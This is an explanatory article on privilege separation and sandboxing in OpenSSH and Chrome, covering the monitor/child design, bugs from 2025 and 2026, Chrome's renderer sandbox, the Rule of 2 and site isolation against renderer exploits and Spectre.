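The list needs regular updates because the child's libraries change. According to recent release notes, OpenSSH had to permit an extra call for a compression library on one type of processor and correct an entry that had wrongly blocked a call on some 32-bit systems. Until version 10.4 in July 2026, a Linux server that failed to start the sandbox logged an error and continued without it. The failure now stops the process. On macOS, Apple has removed the interface that the sandbox depended on. OpenSSH (2026) reported in October that builds made with the newest development kit no longer have a sandbox, and that the developers saw no obvious replacement.

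Privilege separation remained optional for fifteen years, until OpenSSH 7.5 made it mandatory in 2017. The developers' reason, quoted in Linux Pro Magazine's *OpenSSH 7.5 Released*, was that it had been on by default for almost all that time. Few people ran the server without it, so that configuration got little testing. According to a notice from the previous release, reprinted in Xinuos' *openssh 9.9p1a*, sshd with separation disabled created certain sockets for its users with root's privileges instead of the user's own.

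A more fundamental change concerned how the processes start. Modern systems load programs at random addresses to make exploits harder, but a forked process has the same memory layout as its parent, so an attacker who learns an address in one also learns it in the other. In 2004, the developers had made sshd start itself afresh for each connection, which gave every connection a new layout. Within a connection, the monitor and its child still came from the same program and shared a layout.

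In version 9.8, the developers also split the program file. One program, sshd, now listens for connections and starts a second, sshd-session, for each one. The developers explained in the release notes, reproduced on a FreeBSD mailing list, that the listener no longer needs to support the SSH protocol and can be much smaller. They also wrote that they had removed the last way to disable privilege separation and would split the program further.

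In April 2025, OpenSSH 10.0 moved the login code into a third program, sshd-auth. The OpenSSH project says this gives the code that attackers can reach before logging in an "entirely disjoint address space" from the code that handles the rest of the connection. An attacker who takes over sshd-auth finds less code there to reuse in an exploit, and can't use memory addresses learned there to locate the monitor in sshd-session. The server also uses slightly less memory, because the login code is unloaded after login.

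Separate programs have to send each other data that a forked process would inherit. sshd now sends its configuration to sshd-session in a message, and at first a large enough configuration file could overfill the channel and prevent the server from accepting any connection. Version 10.4 added stricter checks on the state that the processes exchange, and a major rewrite of the configuration code so that the configuration could pass between them unchanged. According to OpenSSH (2026), the rewrite broke the names of some login options and wrongly disabled another setting in some places, and version 10.5 fixed both problems a month later.

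On a few old systems, privilege separation was never complete. An older README in the OpenSSH source lists platforms where it ended at login, including Cygwin and OpenServer. In 2026, two researchers independently reported that the process serving a logged-in user kept root's rights on systems where a process can't pass an open file to another and only root can create terminals. Users could make that process do things as root that they weren't allowed to do themselves. OpenSSH switched off the two affected features in version 10.6 and plans to drop support for those systems.

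### The bugs of 2025 and 2026

The flaws OpenSSH listed in 2025 were milder. The worst server flaw let strangers use up the server's memory and processor time before logging in. Another left two kinds of forwarding active after an administrator had disabled them.

The following March, Marc Deslauriers of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, reported another bug from a distribution patch, CVE-2026-3497, in *OpenSSH GSSAPI keyex patch issue* (Deslauriers, 2026). Jeremy Brown had found the flaw in code that many distributions add to support a key exchange method called GSSAPI. When an unexpected message arrived, the code was supposed to end the process, but it called a similarly named function that only queues a disconnect message and returns. *OpenSSH GSSAPI Key Exchange Pre-Authentication Uninitialized Pointer Dereference, Heap Corruption* reports that the child then continued with an uninitialized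 variable, sent its contents to the monitor and might try to free memory at a meaningless address. Deslauriers noted that several versions of the patch were in circulation and that the severity depended on how each distribution had compiled it. Like the XZ backdoor and Red Hat's signal race, this flaw was in code that OpenSSH's own developers did not write or ship.

By August, the developers had received many security reports produced by or with the help of AI models. They wrote that many of the reports described no real danger but that they welcomed them, especially when a person had checked them and proposed a fix. They had also seen several bugs found by an AI tool and then independently by a different researcher. They inferred that attackers could find the same bugs and not report them, and they began to publish each fix when it was ready instead of saving it for the next planned release.

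Some of this work reduced what strangers can reach. Christopher Rohlf of the AI company Anthropic suggested a change, made in version 10.5, that has the server check whether it accepts a type of key before parsing the key. The server had previously parsed some keys that it was going to refuse, and Qualys had used key parsing to time its attack. The same release limits each host key to one signature when a client asks the server to prove that it holds its keys, which reduces the client's ability to make the server sign at will. Rohlf also worked with Anthropic's model Claude to find a bug that version 10.6 fixed. Administrators could write "none" to disable certain options, but in some parts of the configuration sshd treated the word as a file name.

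The most serious bug of 2026 became known in November. Özgün Kültekin, of the security company Wakefield, found that some Linux servers let anyone log in to an account that should reject every password, by typing any password longer than 256 characters. Kültekin used swarms of AI agents to build sshd in different combinations and try about 17,600 unusual logins.

Three individually reasonable decisions had combined to cause it. Since 2012, musl, a small C library used by Alpine Linux and similar systems, had rejected very long passwords by returning an asterisk instead of a hash. In 2016, OpenSSH changed sshd to compute a hash even for accounts without a password, so that nobody could discover which accounts exist by timing the responses. Alpine stored an asterisk for accounts that should never accept a password. When someone entered an overlong password for such an account, sshd compared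 musl's asterisk with the stored one, and they matched.

The monitor compares passwords, so the error was on the privileged side of the divided server. An attacker did not need to corrupt any memory, and a sandbox around the child made no difference. OpenSSH's default settings refuse password logins for root, but on Alpine's official cloud images the default user could become root without a password. PAM had been one of the main sources of problems in the monitor, but systems that used it were safe from this error because PAM made the comparison instead.

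OpenSSH and musl's author each blamed the other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Combined flaws let anyone into Alpine Linux and other distros*. OpenSSH made the first fix. According to Hardwareluxx's *sshole-Sicherheitslücke*, sshd now refuses a login if the stored hash has fewer than four characters.

The developers published the fix one day after they learned of the problem. In the announcement, reprinted in Hansteen's *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (2026), Miller explained that AI agents had recently rediscovered several bugs, sometimes within hours, and that long periods of secrecy before a fix now mainly helped attackers. The first recorded attack came less than nine hours after the bug's publication, according to Help Net Security's *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)* (2026). Previdian, the security firm that recorded the attack, confirmed that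 an attacker had gained root on a machine it had set up as bait. Cybernews' *Hackers log in to Linux systems using any long password* reported that the American cybersecurity agency CISA then gave federal agencies until 12 November, a week after the fix's release, to apply it.

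## Chrome: the privileged browser process and the sandboxed renderer

OpenSSH's monitor handles only a few short requests in a session. A browser is harder to divide because it runs code from every site the user visits. The part that draws pages also has to exchange images, keystrokes and files with the rest for as long as the browser is open. When Google released Chrome in 2008, Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1 normally ran with all the user's rights, so a bug in an image decoder could give a malicious site access to the user's files. Internet Explorer 7 had a protected mode on Windows Vista that blocked writing to those files but not reading them.

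In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (2008), Barth, Jackson and Reis described Chrome's design and compared it to privilege separation in OpenSSH. Chromium is the open-source browser from which Google builds Chrome. The browser process, which they call the browser kernel, acts for the user and has the user's rights. Each renderer acts for the web and runs in a sandbox, where it turns unparsed pages into finished images.

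Chrome's designers assumed an attacker who owns a web site, can get the user to visit it, and knows an unpatched bug that lets them run their own code in the browser. Only the bug is expensive, since Barth and colleagues put the price of the site at about $5, and researchers in an earlier study attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50. Chrome was meant to stop this attacker from installing lasting malware, recording what the user types into other programs, or reading files on the disk.

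Chrome's split between the browser process and the renderer was not meant to protect web sites from one another. An attacker who took over a renderer could obtain the cookies for every site and every password saved in the browser, even though the browser process kept both databases. The browser process had to supply cookies to renderers and relied on them to keep sites apart, whereas OpenSSH's monitor never shares its key.

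### Which process does what

| Renderer | Browser process |
|---|---|
| Parsing of HTML, CSS and XML | Cookie, history and password databases |
| Image decoding | Network connections and their encryption |
| JavaScript and regular expressions | Disk cache and downloads |
| Page layout and drawing | Windows, location bar and clipboard |

Both processes parse web addresses and Unicode text, because nearly every part of a browser handles them. Most other parsing went to the renderer because parsers had caused many earlier vulnerabilities. A few assignments are historical accidents. In 2008, for example, the browser process drew the alert boxes that a page's scripts can open, while the renderer drew drop-down menus.

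Chrome applies the principle even to the small icon that a site supplies for the browser's own interface. The browser process downloads the file and sends it, still compressed, to a renderer, although decoding it in the browser process would be simpler. The renderer decodes the file and returns a plain bitmap, which the browser process copies to the screen. An attacker who exploits a bug in the decoder captures only a renderer, from which they can return the wrong picture.

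The renderer draws each page into an off-screen bitmap, and the browser process copies it into the window. Barth and colleagues say this adds one copy within video memory and has a small effect on speed. Unlike OpenSSH, which keeps bulk data away from the privilege boundary, Chrome sends it across constantly. The browser process only has to copy the pixels, not interpret them.

### Confining a renderer on Windows

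The browser process is also the broker, which starts each renderer, sets its restrictions and decides whether to allow requests that exceed them. On Windows, every process has a token that records its user, groups and privileges. When a process tries to open a file, Windows compares the token with the file's list of permitted users.

According to Chromium's *Sandbox*, the design document for the Windows version, a renderer's token has no privileges, and nearly every identity in it is deny-only. Windows can use a deny-only identity to refuse access but not to grant it, so almost every access check fails. The browser process opens most of the resources the renderer needs and copies their handles, the Windows counterpart of file descriptors, into the renderer. OpenSSH's monitor similarly passes an open terminal to its child.

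A renderer can't start with this token alone, because Windows opens many files while loading a program. The renderer's first thread therefore also has a stronger token, until it calls a function that permanently discards the stronger one. Handles opened with the stronger token stay open after that, so developers have to close every sensitive one before the call, because an attacker could use any that remain to escape the sandbox.

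Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explains that Windows makes no access check when a process uses the screen, keyboard or mouse, so the token can't restrict that use. Chrome covers this gap with a job object and a separate desktop. The job object, which sets limits on a group of processes, prevents the renderer from starting other processes, using the clipboard or accessing windows outside the job. The broker also puts renderers on a separate, invisible desktop because programs on the same desktop can send each other window messages without any security check, and attackers have used such messages against programs with greater rights. The extra desktop takes about 4 megabytes of memory.

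In 2008, the sandbox still had holes. Many USB sticks use the FAT32 file system, which has no lists of permitted users, so a captured renderer could read and write them. On Windows XP, it might also have been able to open its own network connections, although Barth and colleagues tried this and failed. Chrome later added a type of token that denies network access on newer versions of Windows.

Like OpenSSH's sandbox, all these restrictions can fail if the attacker has an exploit for the kernel. Chrome now blocks a renderer's calls to win32k.sys, the part of the kernel that handles windows and graphics, which leaves less kernel code to attack.

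Some code can't be rewritten to work within the sandbox's limits. For this code, the sandbox library intercepts certain Windows calls and forwards them to the broker, which may carry out the call, change it or refuse it. For example, a rule might allow read-only access to files whose names match a pattern. The interception itself provides no security, since an attacker can bypass it by calling Windows directly. The restricted token causes those direct calls to fail.

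### Confining a renderer on Linux

On Linux, Chrome uses two layers of sandboxing that protect different things, according to Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing*. One layer takes resources away from the renderer using namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of part of the system. The renderer's namespaces contain no network connection and none of the user's other programs. According to Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox*, the renderer also gets an empty, read-only file system and loses any special rights it inherited.

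The other layer protects the kernel by using seccomp, the same system-call filter as OpenSSH's sandbox, to refuse calls that a renderer doesn't need. The filter would be difficult to rely on alone, because a call that looks harmless can have surprising effects. For example, Linux presents running processes as files under /proc, so a process with permission to open files may be able to interfere with another process. As with OpenSSH, the list of permitted calls also has to cover those made by third-party libraries, and developers depend on thorough testing to find every call.

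Setting up namespaces used to require a helper program with root privileges, which is itself an attractive target for attackers. Since version 43, Chrome has not used the helper on kernels that let ordinary users create namespaces.

### Uploading a file

Chrome needed a way to grant access to one file at a time, because a sandbox that blocked all file access, though simple, would stop users from attaching documents to emails. One earlier product ran Firefox in a virtual machine that had no access to the user's files, even those the user wanted to upload.

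When the user clicks an upload button, the browser process displays the file picker. It records which file the user chose and which renderer may upload it. Dragging a file onto a page grants the same permission, which ends when that renderer exits. Choosing the file already shows what the user wants, so they never see a separate security prompt. A compromised renderer can't forge the choice, because the file picker belongs to the browser process.

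The permission is broader than the user might expect because it applies to the whole renderer, which may send the file to any site. Barth and colleagues accepted this because a narrower permission would have required the browser process to interpret what was happening inside the page.

The browser process also places simple limits on other requests. It forwards keystrokes to a renderer only while the page has focus, saves downloads in one directory and rejects certain dangerous file names. Any renderer may request an ordinary web address, but most may not request one that begins with "file", since that would let them read the disk. If the user opens a local document, Chrome displays it in a renderer reserved for local files.

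A bug tested the last of these checks before Chrome's first public release. An XML document can include text from another address, and the renderer's XML parser followed such references without checking them. Barth and colleagues wrote a document that referred to a file on the user's disk. The renderer passed on the request, and the browser process refused it. When the document referred to another web site instead, the browser process fetched the page, and the document could read it. They found the bug after building the sandbox, so they couldn't have designed the sandbox around it. The result matched their claims about the design, including that it didn't protect sites from each other.

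### Counting old vulnerabilities

A single bug is weak evidence, so Barth and colleagues also examined the vulnerabilities that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari patched between July 2007 and July 2008. They determined which part of Chrome would have contained each one.

| Vulnerabilities | Renderer | Browser process | Unclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87 | 33 | 9 | 129 |
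| Those that let an attacker run arbitrary code | 38 | 11 | 5 | 54 |

The renderer would have contained 67.4% of all the vulnerabilities and 70.4% of the most serious. This is better evidence than the line count for OpenSSH, which is only informative if bugs are spread evenly over the code. Chromium's renderer had about 1,000,000 lines and its browser process about 700,000, which works out to 87 vulnerabilities per million lines in the renderer and 47 in the browser process. The comparison is rough, because the line counts are Chromium's and the vulnerabilities came from other browsers, but it supports the idea that code for parsing web pages is unusually prone to vulnerabilities.

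Of the 11 serious bugs in the browser process, 8 came from passing poorly checked values to system calls. In one, a browser failed to sanitize a parameter before asking Windows to open an external program. The browser has to make such calls somewhere, so moving more code into sandboxes would not have removed these bugs. Further sandboxing could have contained at most 3 more of the 54 serious bugs, and Barth and colleagues concluded that Chrome already had most of the benefit of sandboxing.

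The figures are weak evidence of how many attacks would fail. About a fifth of the serious bugs were in the browser process, and an attacker with several exploits can choose one that works there. Four of the five unclassified bugs involved ActiveX plug-ins, and Chrome ran its own plug-ins outside the sandbox. Even a bug in the renderer still helps an attacker, who can use it to get other sites' data and to attack the browser process.

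Bug counts from undivided browsers also leave out those that the division creates. Those browsers did not pass messages between a renderer and a browser process as Chrome does, so they could not have bugs in the code that reads such messages. In OpenSSH, errors in how the monitor handled the child's requests became one of the main groups of later flaws.

The totals also depend on how browser makers counted and reported bugs. Mozilla often used one catalogue number for 20 or 30 separate memory bugs in Firefox, and makers of closed-source browsers didn't have to report bugs they had found themselves. In the blog post *Security Architecture*, Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008) called the number of vulnerabilities a less than ideal metric and claimed only that sandboxing was likely to help.

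Search effort matters even more. Chrome Releases' *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) reports 370 security fixes in a single July 2026 update, nearly three times the number of vulnerabilities in the whole 2008 study. Bawa (2026), in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, had already attributed a rise in reported bugs to AI models getting better at finding them. Android Enterprise Community's *Strengthening Chrome Enterprise Security* reports that one such AI search found a sandbox escape that had been in Chrome's code for over 13 years, so any count of known bugs from those years would have missed it.

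### The Rule of 2

Later experience cast doubt on the conclusion that more sandboxing would achieve little. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* reports that, as of March 2019, all but about 5 of 130 public critical-severity bugs were obviously due to memory corruption. Sandboxes and safer languages can mitigate such bugs. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, but 130 bugs in Chromium itself are a better guide to Chromium than 11 from other browsers.

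The rule, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates to 2019, tells developers where new code may run. Code may have at most two of these properties:

- It handles untrustworthy input.
- Its language does not prevent memory errors, as with C and C++.
- It runs with high privilege.

A C++ image decoder for web pages processes untrustworthy input in a memory-unsafe language, so it must run in a sandbox. Running it in the browser process, which has high privilege, would break Chrome's Rule of 2, and Chrome's security team will generally not approve it. The developer could move the decoder into a sandboxed process or rewrite it in a memory-safe language such as Rust. If the input comes only from Google and a cryptographic check confirms this, the developer may keep the decoder in the browser process.

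The approach in the icon example has become a general technique called normalization. A sandboxed process converts a complicated format, such as a PNG image, into a much simpler one, and the privileged process accepts only the simple one. An attacker who takes over the sandboxed process can still send the privileged process any data, but the code that receives it is small and easy to test.

Some code in the privileged process has to read these messages, and Chromium's developers mostly write it in C++ because it must be fast. They accept the risk and test the code with many random inputs. They also list known violations, and have removed some by replacing the C++ parser for JSON, a common data format, with one in Rust. In 2026, Bawa reported that the team had also begun moving ChildProcessSecurityPolicy, the code that checks what renderers may access, to Rust.

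The rule mainly addresses memory errors and doesn't prevent a privileged process from acting on a bad value that it has parsed correctly. Chromium gives the example of a file path containing "../", which can lead outside the intended directory. The 8 badly checked system calls of 2008 were problems of this kind, and rewriting the browser process in Rust would not by itself have fixed them.

### Plug-ins and the network stack

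Chrome made two large exceptions to its design so that existing sites would work and pages would load quickly. To test compatibility, Barth and colleagues ran 10,115 tests from the WebKit project, of which their version passed 99%, and visited the 500 most popular sites by hand. OP, a stricter research browser, supported neither uploads nor downloads and could not have run Gmail.

Many popular sites relied on plug-ins such as Adobe's Flash, which played video and animations. Flash used the microphone and camera and wrote to the disk to update itself, so it would not have worked properly in the sandbox. Chrome ran each plug-in outside the sandbox, in its own process with all the user's rights. A crash in Flash no longer took down the browser, but an attacker who exploited Flash could still install malware. An experimental option put plug-ins in the sandbox at the risk of breaking them.

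Google took seven years to close this gap. Chromium Blog (2010) announced that Chrome would include Flash in its automatic updates and run a PDF viewer inside the sandbox. Google also introduced PPAPI, a new plug-in interface that worked with sandboxed processes. In September 2013, Schuh (2013) announced the end of the old interface, NPAPI. Threatpost's *Google Shuts Off NPAPI in Chrome* reported that he called its design a leading cause of crashes and security incidents. *Chrome for Linux planning to drop NPAPI support as soon as April* (PhistucK, 2014) quoted Matt Giuca, a Chromium developer, who wrote that any plug-in using NPAPI could take over the user's machine. Chrome 45 removed NPAPI in September 2015, and *Chrome 45 appears and NPAPI plug-in support disappears* (Jason, 2015) noted that users would lose Java and Silverlight. By then, web standards could do much of what plug-ins had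 done, so Google could drop compatibility that it had needed in 2008.

The network stack has been harder to confine. In the 2008 design, the browser process parsed HTTP response headers and decompressed response bodies. OpenSSH had moved decompression out of its privileged process, but Barth and colleagues thought that doing the same in Chrome would complicate the network code and slow it down.

Chrome later moved this code into a separate network process but did not sandbox that process everywhere. Chromium's *Process Sandboxes by Platform* lists the network process as unsandboxed on Windows, Linux and Android as of version 128. Developers enabled its sandbox by default on Windows to prepare for a full launch, but Harris (2025) withdrew the change that December in *Revert "Enable network sandbox by default on Windows"*. Bawa still described the sandbox as an experiment the following April.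 Mondoo's *CVE-2026-8530* describes a memory error in the Windows network code that might have let an attacker who had compromised a renderer escape its sandbox. Version 148 fixed the error.

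## Chrome: one process per web site

In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong", arguing that taking rights away from a program does little good if the program still handles the data its users care about. He had written qmail, a mail server in which nobody had found a security hole in ten years.

One of his examples was Netscape, an early browser that used a helper program to look up the network addresses of web sites. Researchers had confined the helper so that it couldn't read the disk. But a bug later found in a library it used still let an attacker take over the helper, send the browser to false addresses and steal the user's connections, so the confinement didn't make fixing the bug any less necessary.

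Bernstein was equally critical of his own program, qmail. He had written in its documentation that an intruder who captured five of its programs still couldn't take over the machine. He later thought this missed the point, because an intruder who captured just one of them could steal and alter all outgoing mail. qmail had stayed safe because it had very few bugs, and he thought its privilege separation hadn't helped at all.

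He reserved the word "untrusted" for code that can't violate the user's security requirements whatever it does. A program that only decompresses one JPEG image can meet this standard inside a tight sandbox. Attackers who take control of it can make it produce any picture, but they could have done that by sending a different JPEG. A program that handles data from several sources can't meet the standard until someone divides it further. The browser was one of his examples, because the operating system doesn't stop one page from stealing another page's data inside the same program.

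*Qmail retrospective* (2025), a reply on a programmer's blog, defends limiting the damage an attacker can do, arguing that crashing an online shop does less harm than stealing its customers' names and card numbers. This is true, but it doesn't really contradict Bernstein, since a boundary around the card numbers protects what the customers care about.

Chrome's 2008 design was open to his objection, because an attacker who compromised a renderer could still obtain every site's cookies and stored passwords. Those are much of what a thief would want from someone who reads mail and banks on the web. Barth and colleagues had accepted this risk so that existing sites would keep working and the browser process would need only coarse rules. Their design did meet at least one of the user's requirements, which was to keep malware off the machine.

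Pages from different sites also shared renderers routinely. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome usually kept an iframe, a page embedded in another page, in the same process as the page around it. Following a link normally didn't change the process either. An attacker could therefore embed the user's mail site in a hostile page, and Chrome would load the mail into the attacker's process. Only the renderer's own code enforced the same-origin policy, the rule that scripts from one origin can't read another's data. (An origin is a combination of protocol, host name and port.)

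### Two attackers

Google responded with site isolation, which limits each renderer to documents and data from one site. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) describe the design and its results in *Site Isolation*. They consider two attackers, both seeking another site's data.

A renderer exploit attacker has found a bug that lets them bypass the renderer's security checks or run their own code there. They can read everything in the renderer's memory and forge messages to the browser process, for example by claiming to be the user's bank and requesting its cookies.

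The memory disclosure attacker can read the renderer's memory but can't run arbitrary code or forge messages. This attacker became a practical concern in January 2018, when researchers published Spectre, a processor attack. Google had already been working for years on site isolation as a defence against renderer bugs.

Spectre exploits guesses that processors make to save time. When a program checks whether a position lies inside an array, the processor may guess that it does and continue before the check is complete. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded stays in its cache, a small store of recently used memory. A hostile script can train the processor to predict valid positions and then supply one far outside the array. Before the check finishes, the processor reads a byte that the script isn't allowed to read and uses its value to choose another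 location to load. The script then times reads from all the possible locations. The fastest is the one already in the cache, which reveals the byte's value.

Spectre can leak the contents of a browser process even when the JavaScript engine checks every access correctly, so fixing browser bugs can't remove the threat.

### Why the data had to move

Browser makers at first tried to make Spectre harder to carry out by reducing the precision of scripts' clocks to 20 microseconds or even a millisecond. They also disabled SharedArrayBuffer, which lets scripts share memory, because attackers can use it to build a precise clock. Disabling it broke legitimate applications, including the design program AutoCAD. Reis and colleagues thought the measure was ineffective anyway, since scripts can build clocks in many other ways and can amplify a small timing difference until a coarse clock detects it.

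Another option was to have the JavaScript compiler add instructions that stop the processor from speculatively executing code before a check finishes. These instructions slow some workloads by up to 15%, and the compiler would need defenses against every variant of the attack. Chrome's JavaScript team concluded that this was impractical.

Site isolation assumes that an attacker may be able to read the entire process it runs in. Oskov and Reis write in *Site Isolation*, the slides of a conference talk, that the browser must keep "data worth stealing" out of that process. If the bank's page is in another process, the hostile script cannot address the page's memory. With site isolation enabled, Chrome could restore SharedArrayBuffer and precise clocks and remove the compiler's extra instructions.

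The protection depends on the process boundary. Some related attacks, such as Microarchitectural Data Sampling, leak data between processes or from the kernel, and only changes to the hardware or operating system can stop them. Bernstein noted in 2007 that his sandboxes relied on the processor not leaking secrets between processes, an assumption he called debatable.

### Locking a renderer to a site

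Chrome defines a site more broadly than an origin, ignoring subdomains and port numbers. For example, the origin https://mail.example.com:8000 belongs to the site https://example.com. Chrome assigns processes by site because pages could change a setting called document.domain to access pages on related subdomains, and pages with such access had to share a process. Up to 13.4% of page loads used this setting.

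Before a renderer receives any content, the browser process works out the site from the address and locks the renderer to it. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, the lock stays the same for as long as the browser process keeps its record of that renderer, even if the renderer crashes and restarts. When the renderer requests cookies, stored passwords or the use of a microphone, the browser process compares the request with the lock. A working renderer never requests another site's data, so the browser process can treat such a request as a sign of compromise and end the renderer. OpenSSH's monitor responds similarly to a forbidden request.

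The check works only if the browser process relies on its own record of the renderer's site. Oskov and Reis give an example from IndexedDB, the database in which sites store data inside the browser. Each request to open a database included the origin that the renderer claimed to represent, so an attacker who controlled a renderer could name any origin and list, read or delete its databases. Google removed the origin from the request so that attackers could no longer forge it. The OpenSSH developers made a similar fix in 2015, when they stopped the monitor from using a user name supplied by the child.

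### One page in several processes

Embedded frames required the largest change. A news page may contain an advertisement from another company and a video from a third, and site isolation puts each in its own renderer process. Earlier research browsers did this, but none supported the whole web.

The frames still have to work as one page. For instance, scripts may send messages between frames from different sites and look up a frame by name. Each renderer therefore holds a small stand-in for every frame that runs in another renderer. When a script sends a message to a stand-in, the browser process forwards it to the renderer with the real frame. The stand-ins contain details such as the frame's name but not its full web address, because an address can contain secrets.

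Each renderer draws its own frames, and a separate process combines the images. If the outer page's renderer combined them, an attacker who controlled it could read the text of an embedded mail page from its image. To route a mouse click, the browser process has to work out which frame is under the pointer. In complicated layouts it queries the surrounding page's renderer, without passing on any other details of the click.

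Many ordinary features had relied on access to the whole page. Chrome used to search for a word by going through all the frames in one process. Now the browser process has to collect results from several renderers without telling any of them whether another found a match. Oskov and Reis list about 30 features that needed changes, including printing, spellchecking and screen readers.

### Filtering what arrives from the network

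Separate processes don't help if the attacker's renderer can request the secret. Web pages may include images and scripts from any site, so a hostile page could request the user's inbox as if it were an image. The image would fail to display, but the contents of the inbox would already be in the attacker's process.

Chrome prevents this with Cross-Origin Read Blocking, a filter in its network code that stops a renderer from receiving other sites' HTML, XML and JSON files unless those sites have allowed access. These formats usually carry documents and data, and a page has no legitimate reason to load them as images or scripts. The filter has to run outside the renderer so that a compromised renderer can't switch it off.

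Servers often mislabel files, and many scripts are labeled as HTML. A filter that relied on labels alone would block 20% of responses and break many sites. Chrome therefore also checks the beginning of each file and blocks it only if the content matches the label. This reduces blocked responses to less than 1%, and most of those blocks have no visible effect. Chrome lets doubtful files through, including files valid as both HTML and JavaScript, so some sensitive data can still reach the wrong renderer.

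### What isolation cost

The work took five years and around 350 contributors, who changed or added almost 450,000 lines of code in 9,000 files. That is more than a hundred times the roughly 4,000 lines that Provos and colleagues changed or added to divide OpenSSH. Chrome already had separate processes and a sandbox when the project began, so nearly all this effort went into moving the boundary between processes without breaking existing web sites.

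Reis and colleagues measured how site isolation affected speed and memory by comparing equal groups of Windows users with and without it for two weeks in October 2018. First paint is when the first text or image of a page appears, and a quarter of the measurements fall below the 25th percentile.

| Measure | Without isolation | With isolation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory, 25th percentile | 353 MB | 398 MB | 12.6% |
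| Total memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB | 8.6% |
| First paint, all navigations, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms | 2.25% |
| First paint, all navigations, 99th percentile | 14.6 s | 14.8 s | 1.58% |
| First paint, back and forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms | 28.3% |
| First paint, back and forward, 99th percentile | 4,637 ms | 4,952 ms | 6.8% |

Users at the 99th percentile had about 50% more renderers, but memory rose far less because each renderer had less to do. Chrome also lets frames from the same site share a renderer, even across tabs, which saves more memory for someone with several tabs open than for someone with one. When Reis and colleagues loaded individual pages in an otherwise empty browser, the extra memory reached 89% for a page that needed ten renderers.

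The share of navigations that moved to a different process rose from 5.73% to 56%, yet page loading hardly slowed. Chrome starts the new renderer while it waits for the network, and it usually keeps a spare one ready. Going back or forward often loads a page from the local cache, so Chrome has little or no network delay during which to start a process. Load time for these navigations rose by 28.3%, but that is only 50 milliseconds.

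Google released the feature in stages to limit the damage from mistakes. Chrome 56 separated web pages from extensions, which have greater privileges. This change affected only about 1% of page loads. From Chrome 63, companies could isolate sites of their choice, and they reported at least 24 early problems. In 2018, Chrome 67 isolated all sites on desktop computers. At each stage, Google first enabled the change for a fraction of users and watched for crashes and slowdowns.

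The desktop release defended mainly against Spectre, because the browser process did not yet check enough of the renderer's requests. Chrome 77 added many of the missing checks in September 2019. According to the Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019), they helped protect many types of data, including cookies and stored passwords, even from an attacker running code in a renderer, though some exceptions remained.

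### Fewer reports of one kind of bug

To estimate the benefit, Reis and colleagues reviewed the security bugs reported in Chrome from 2014 to 2018. They found 94 that let an attacker bypass the same-origin policy and read documents from other origins. Site isolation mitigates these bugs by keeping documents from other sites out of the attacker's process. Chrome doesn't separate origins within one site, and the filter misses some data, but the protection doesn't depend on finding each mistake in the renderer's checks.

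Reports of such bugs fell from 9 in the six months before the desktop release to 2 in the six months after. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, 2 or fewer of the 11 reports would fall in the later period only about 3% of the time. The fall may reflect a change in what researchers looked for as much as a change in the code. A bug that no longer exposes another site's data on a desktop is less worth reporting, though Google still fixed such bugs to protect mobile devices. Site isolation would also mitigate the two later bugs.

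Renderers themselves did not become much safer. *Site Isolation*, Chromium's overview of the feature, counts 10 potentially exploitable renderer bugs in version 69, then 5, 13, 13 and 15 in the next four versions. At that rate, an attacker is likely to get into a renderer eventually, so the benefit of site isolation depends on what the attacker can reach from there.

Researchers also began to attack the isolation. One target was the blob URL, a temporary address that a page can create for data it has made. The address includes the page's origin, and the browser process failed to compare this origin with the renderer's lock. An attacker who controlled a renderer could forge a victim's origin, and Chrome would then run the attacker's script in the victim's process. Google paid $8,000 for the report, according to Oskov and Reis.

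Such bugs have continued to appear. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-8010* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker who had already taken control of a renderer bypass site isolation. Google rated it low in severity and fixed it in version 148. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11056* describes another badly checked input in the site isolation code on Windows, which might have let such an attacker escape the sandbox. Google rated it medium and fixed it in version 149. The browser process had no such code to attack in 2008 because it didn't try to tell sites apart.

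### What stayed exposed

Chrome still loads images, video, style sheets and scripts from other sites into a page's renderer. In the months after the desktop release, Google received reports of 14 bugs that let an attacker steal images or other media across sites. Reis and colleagues left images in the page's renderer because moving them out would have added much complexity and many more pictures to combine. They advised site owners to keep secrets out of scripts and style sheets and to refuse unwanted requests for sensitive images.

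In 2019 several checks also remained inside the renderer, where an attacker could skip them. These included restrictions that a page can place on an embedded document, such as forbidding it to open new windows. Some browser extensions could still fetch data from many sites through an ordinary page's renderer, which weakened the filter. Google persuaded extension developers to change this, and the share of users affected fell from 14% to 2%. Separate processes also did not prevent five reported attacks in which a page learned something about another site from how long an event took.

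Site isolation answers Bernstein well for documents and stored data from different sites. An attacker who takes over the renderer for their own site can control how that site looks and read what it stores, but they could do that already. With respect to the bank's data, that renderer is close to untrusted code in Bernstein's strict sense, as long as the kernel, the processor and the browser process's checks all work.

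Bernstein would still have grounds to object when one site combines data from several people. Suppose a webmail site displays a picture that a stranger attached to a message. Chrome keeps image decoding out of the browser process because it is dangerous, but the renderer that decodes the picture also holds the user's mail. If the stranger exploits a bug in the decoder, they control that renderer and can read the other messages. Locking the renderer to the mail site doesn't prevent this, because its requests for mail come from the right site. Bernstein's remedy was to decode each image in its own sandbox and merge the results as late as possible.

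### Coverage in 2026

Protection also depends on the device. In mid-2026, the documentation from Chromium listed these levels:

| Platform | Sites with their own renderers |
|---|---|
| Windows, macOS, Linux and ChromeOS | All |
| Android with at least 2 GB of memory | Those most likely to hold personal data |
| Android with less memory, and pages shown inside Android apps through WebView | None |
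| iPhone and iPad | None |

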